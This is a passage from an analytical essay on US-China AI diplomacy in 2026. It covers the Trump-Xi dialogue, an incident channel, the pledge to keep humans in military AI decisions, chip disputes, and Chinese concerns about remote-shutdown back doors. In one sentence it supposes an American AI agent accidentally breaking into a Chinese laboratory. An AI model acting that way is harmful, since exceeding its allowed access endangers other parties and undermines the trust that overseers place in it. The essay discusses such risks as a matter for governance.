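Their pessimism and the hopes for flexHEGs conflict less than they seem to, because limits on the amount of computing look much easier to verify than limits on what a model is used for. A chip might prove how much computing went into a training run without revealing anything about the model, but it could not easily prove that the model had no military use.

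### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Actual diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. In May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping told their representatives to set up a channel for talks on AI, and officials discussed the subject during trade consultations in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called these exchanges candid and constructive.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two countries agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred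 term. But the bulletin from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, refers only to artificial intelligence (*Urgent*, 2026).

Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the two sides would use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI and create a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

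Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting that year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed on basic safety rules, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions a planned joint action plan for "strategic stability". The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

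That commitment covers more decisions than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It may also require less, since an officer who approves whatever a computer recommends is arguably "involved". The incident channel looks more useful, because Washington could use it to tell Beijing quickly if an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese laboratory.

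The talks have not settled the dispute over chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes AI chips and export controls as major unresolved disputes. The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen, so in Mueller's terms, Beijing received reassuring words along with a new restriction. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new limits will test the improvement in relations.

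### Chinese views

Chinese commentary on the talks has concentrated on practical rules. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, published a post on what the November dialogue should discuss, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Drawing on conversations with people close to the negotiations, the post calls for shared definitions of a serious AI risk and a severe loss of control. It also calls for the countries to agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens to a government that fails to report one. It argues that other countries should have a larger say.

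A shared definition of loss of control would be a step towards the clearer red lines that supporters of deterrence want, and it would involve no threat. In the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that the countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Beijing has long objected to chip controls. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". It also opposes using AI to endanger other states' sovereignty, and Patell and Guest want the United States to make a similar promise.

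Chinese officials are suspicious of controls inside chips, too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips. Yuyuan Tantian warned the following month that the chip could contain a back door for remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China may have been partly trying to promote its own chips, but an off-switch designed only by Americans would confirm its fear of remote shutdown. Chinese officials would be more likely to accept one that Chinese engineers had helped design and test.

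China's complaints about hacking give a rough idea of how it would react to threats of sabotage. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which supplies the precise time that communications, finance and power networks need, and presented the intrusion as an attack on critical infrastructure. China would probably describe an American threat to disable its AI projects in the same way, even if the United States said the threat was meant to be stabilising. However, China's public statements are an imperfect guide to its private calculations, since it also denies the Volt Typhoon intrusions.
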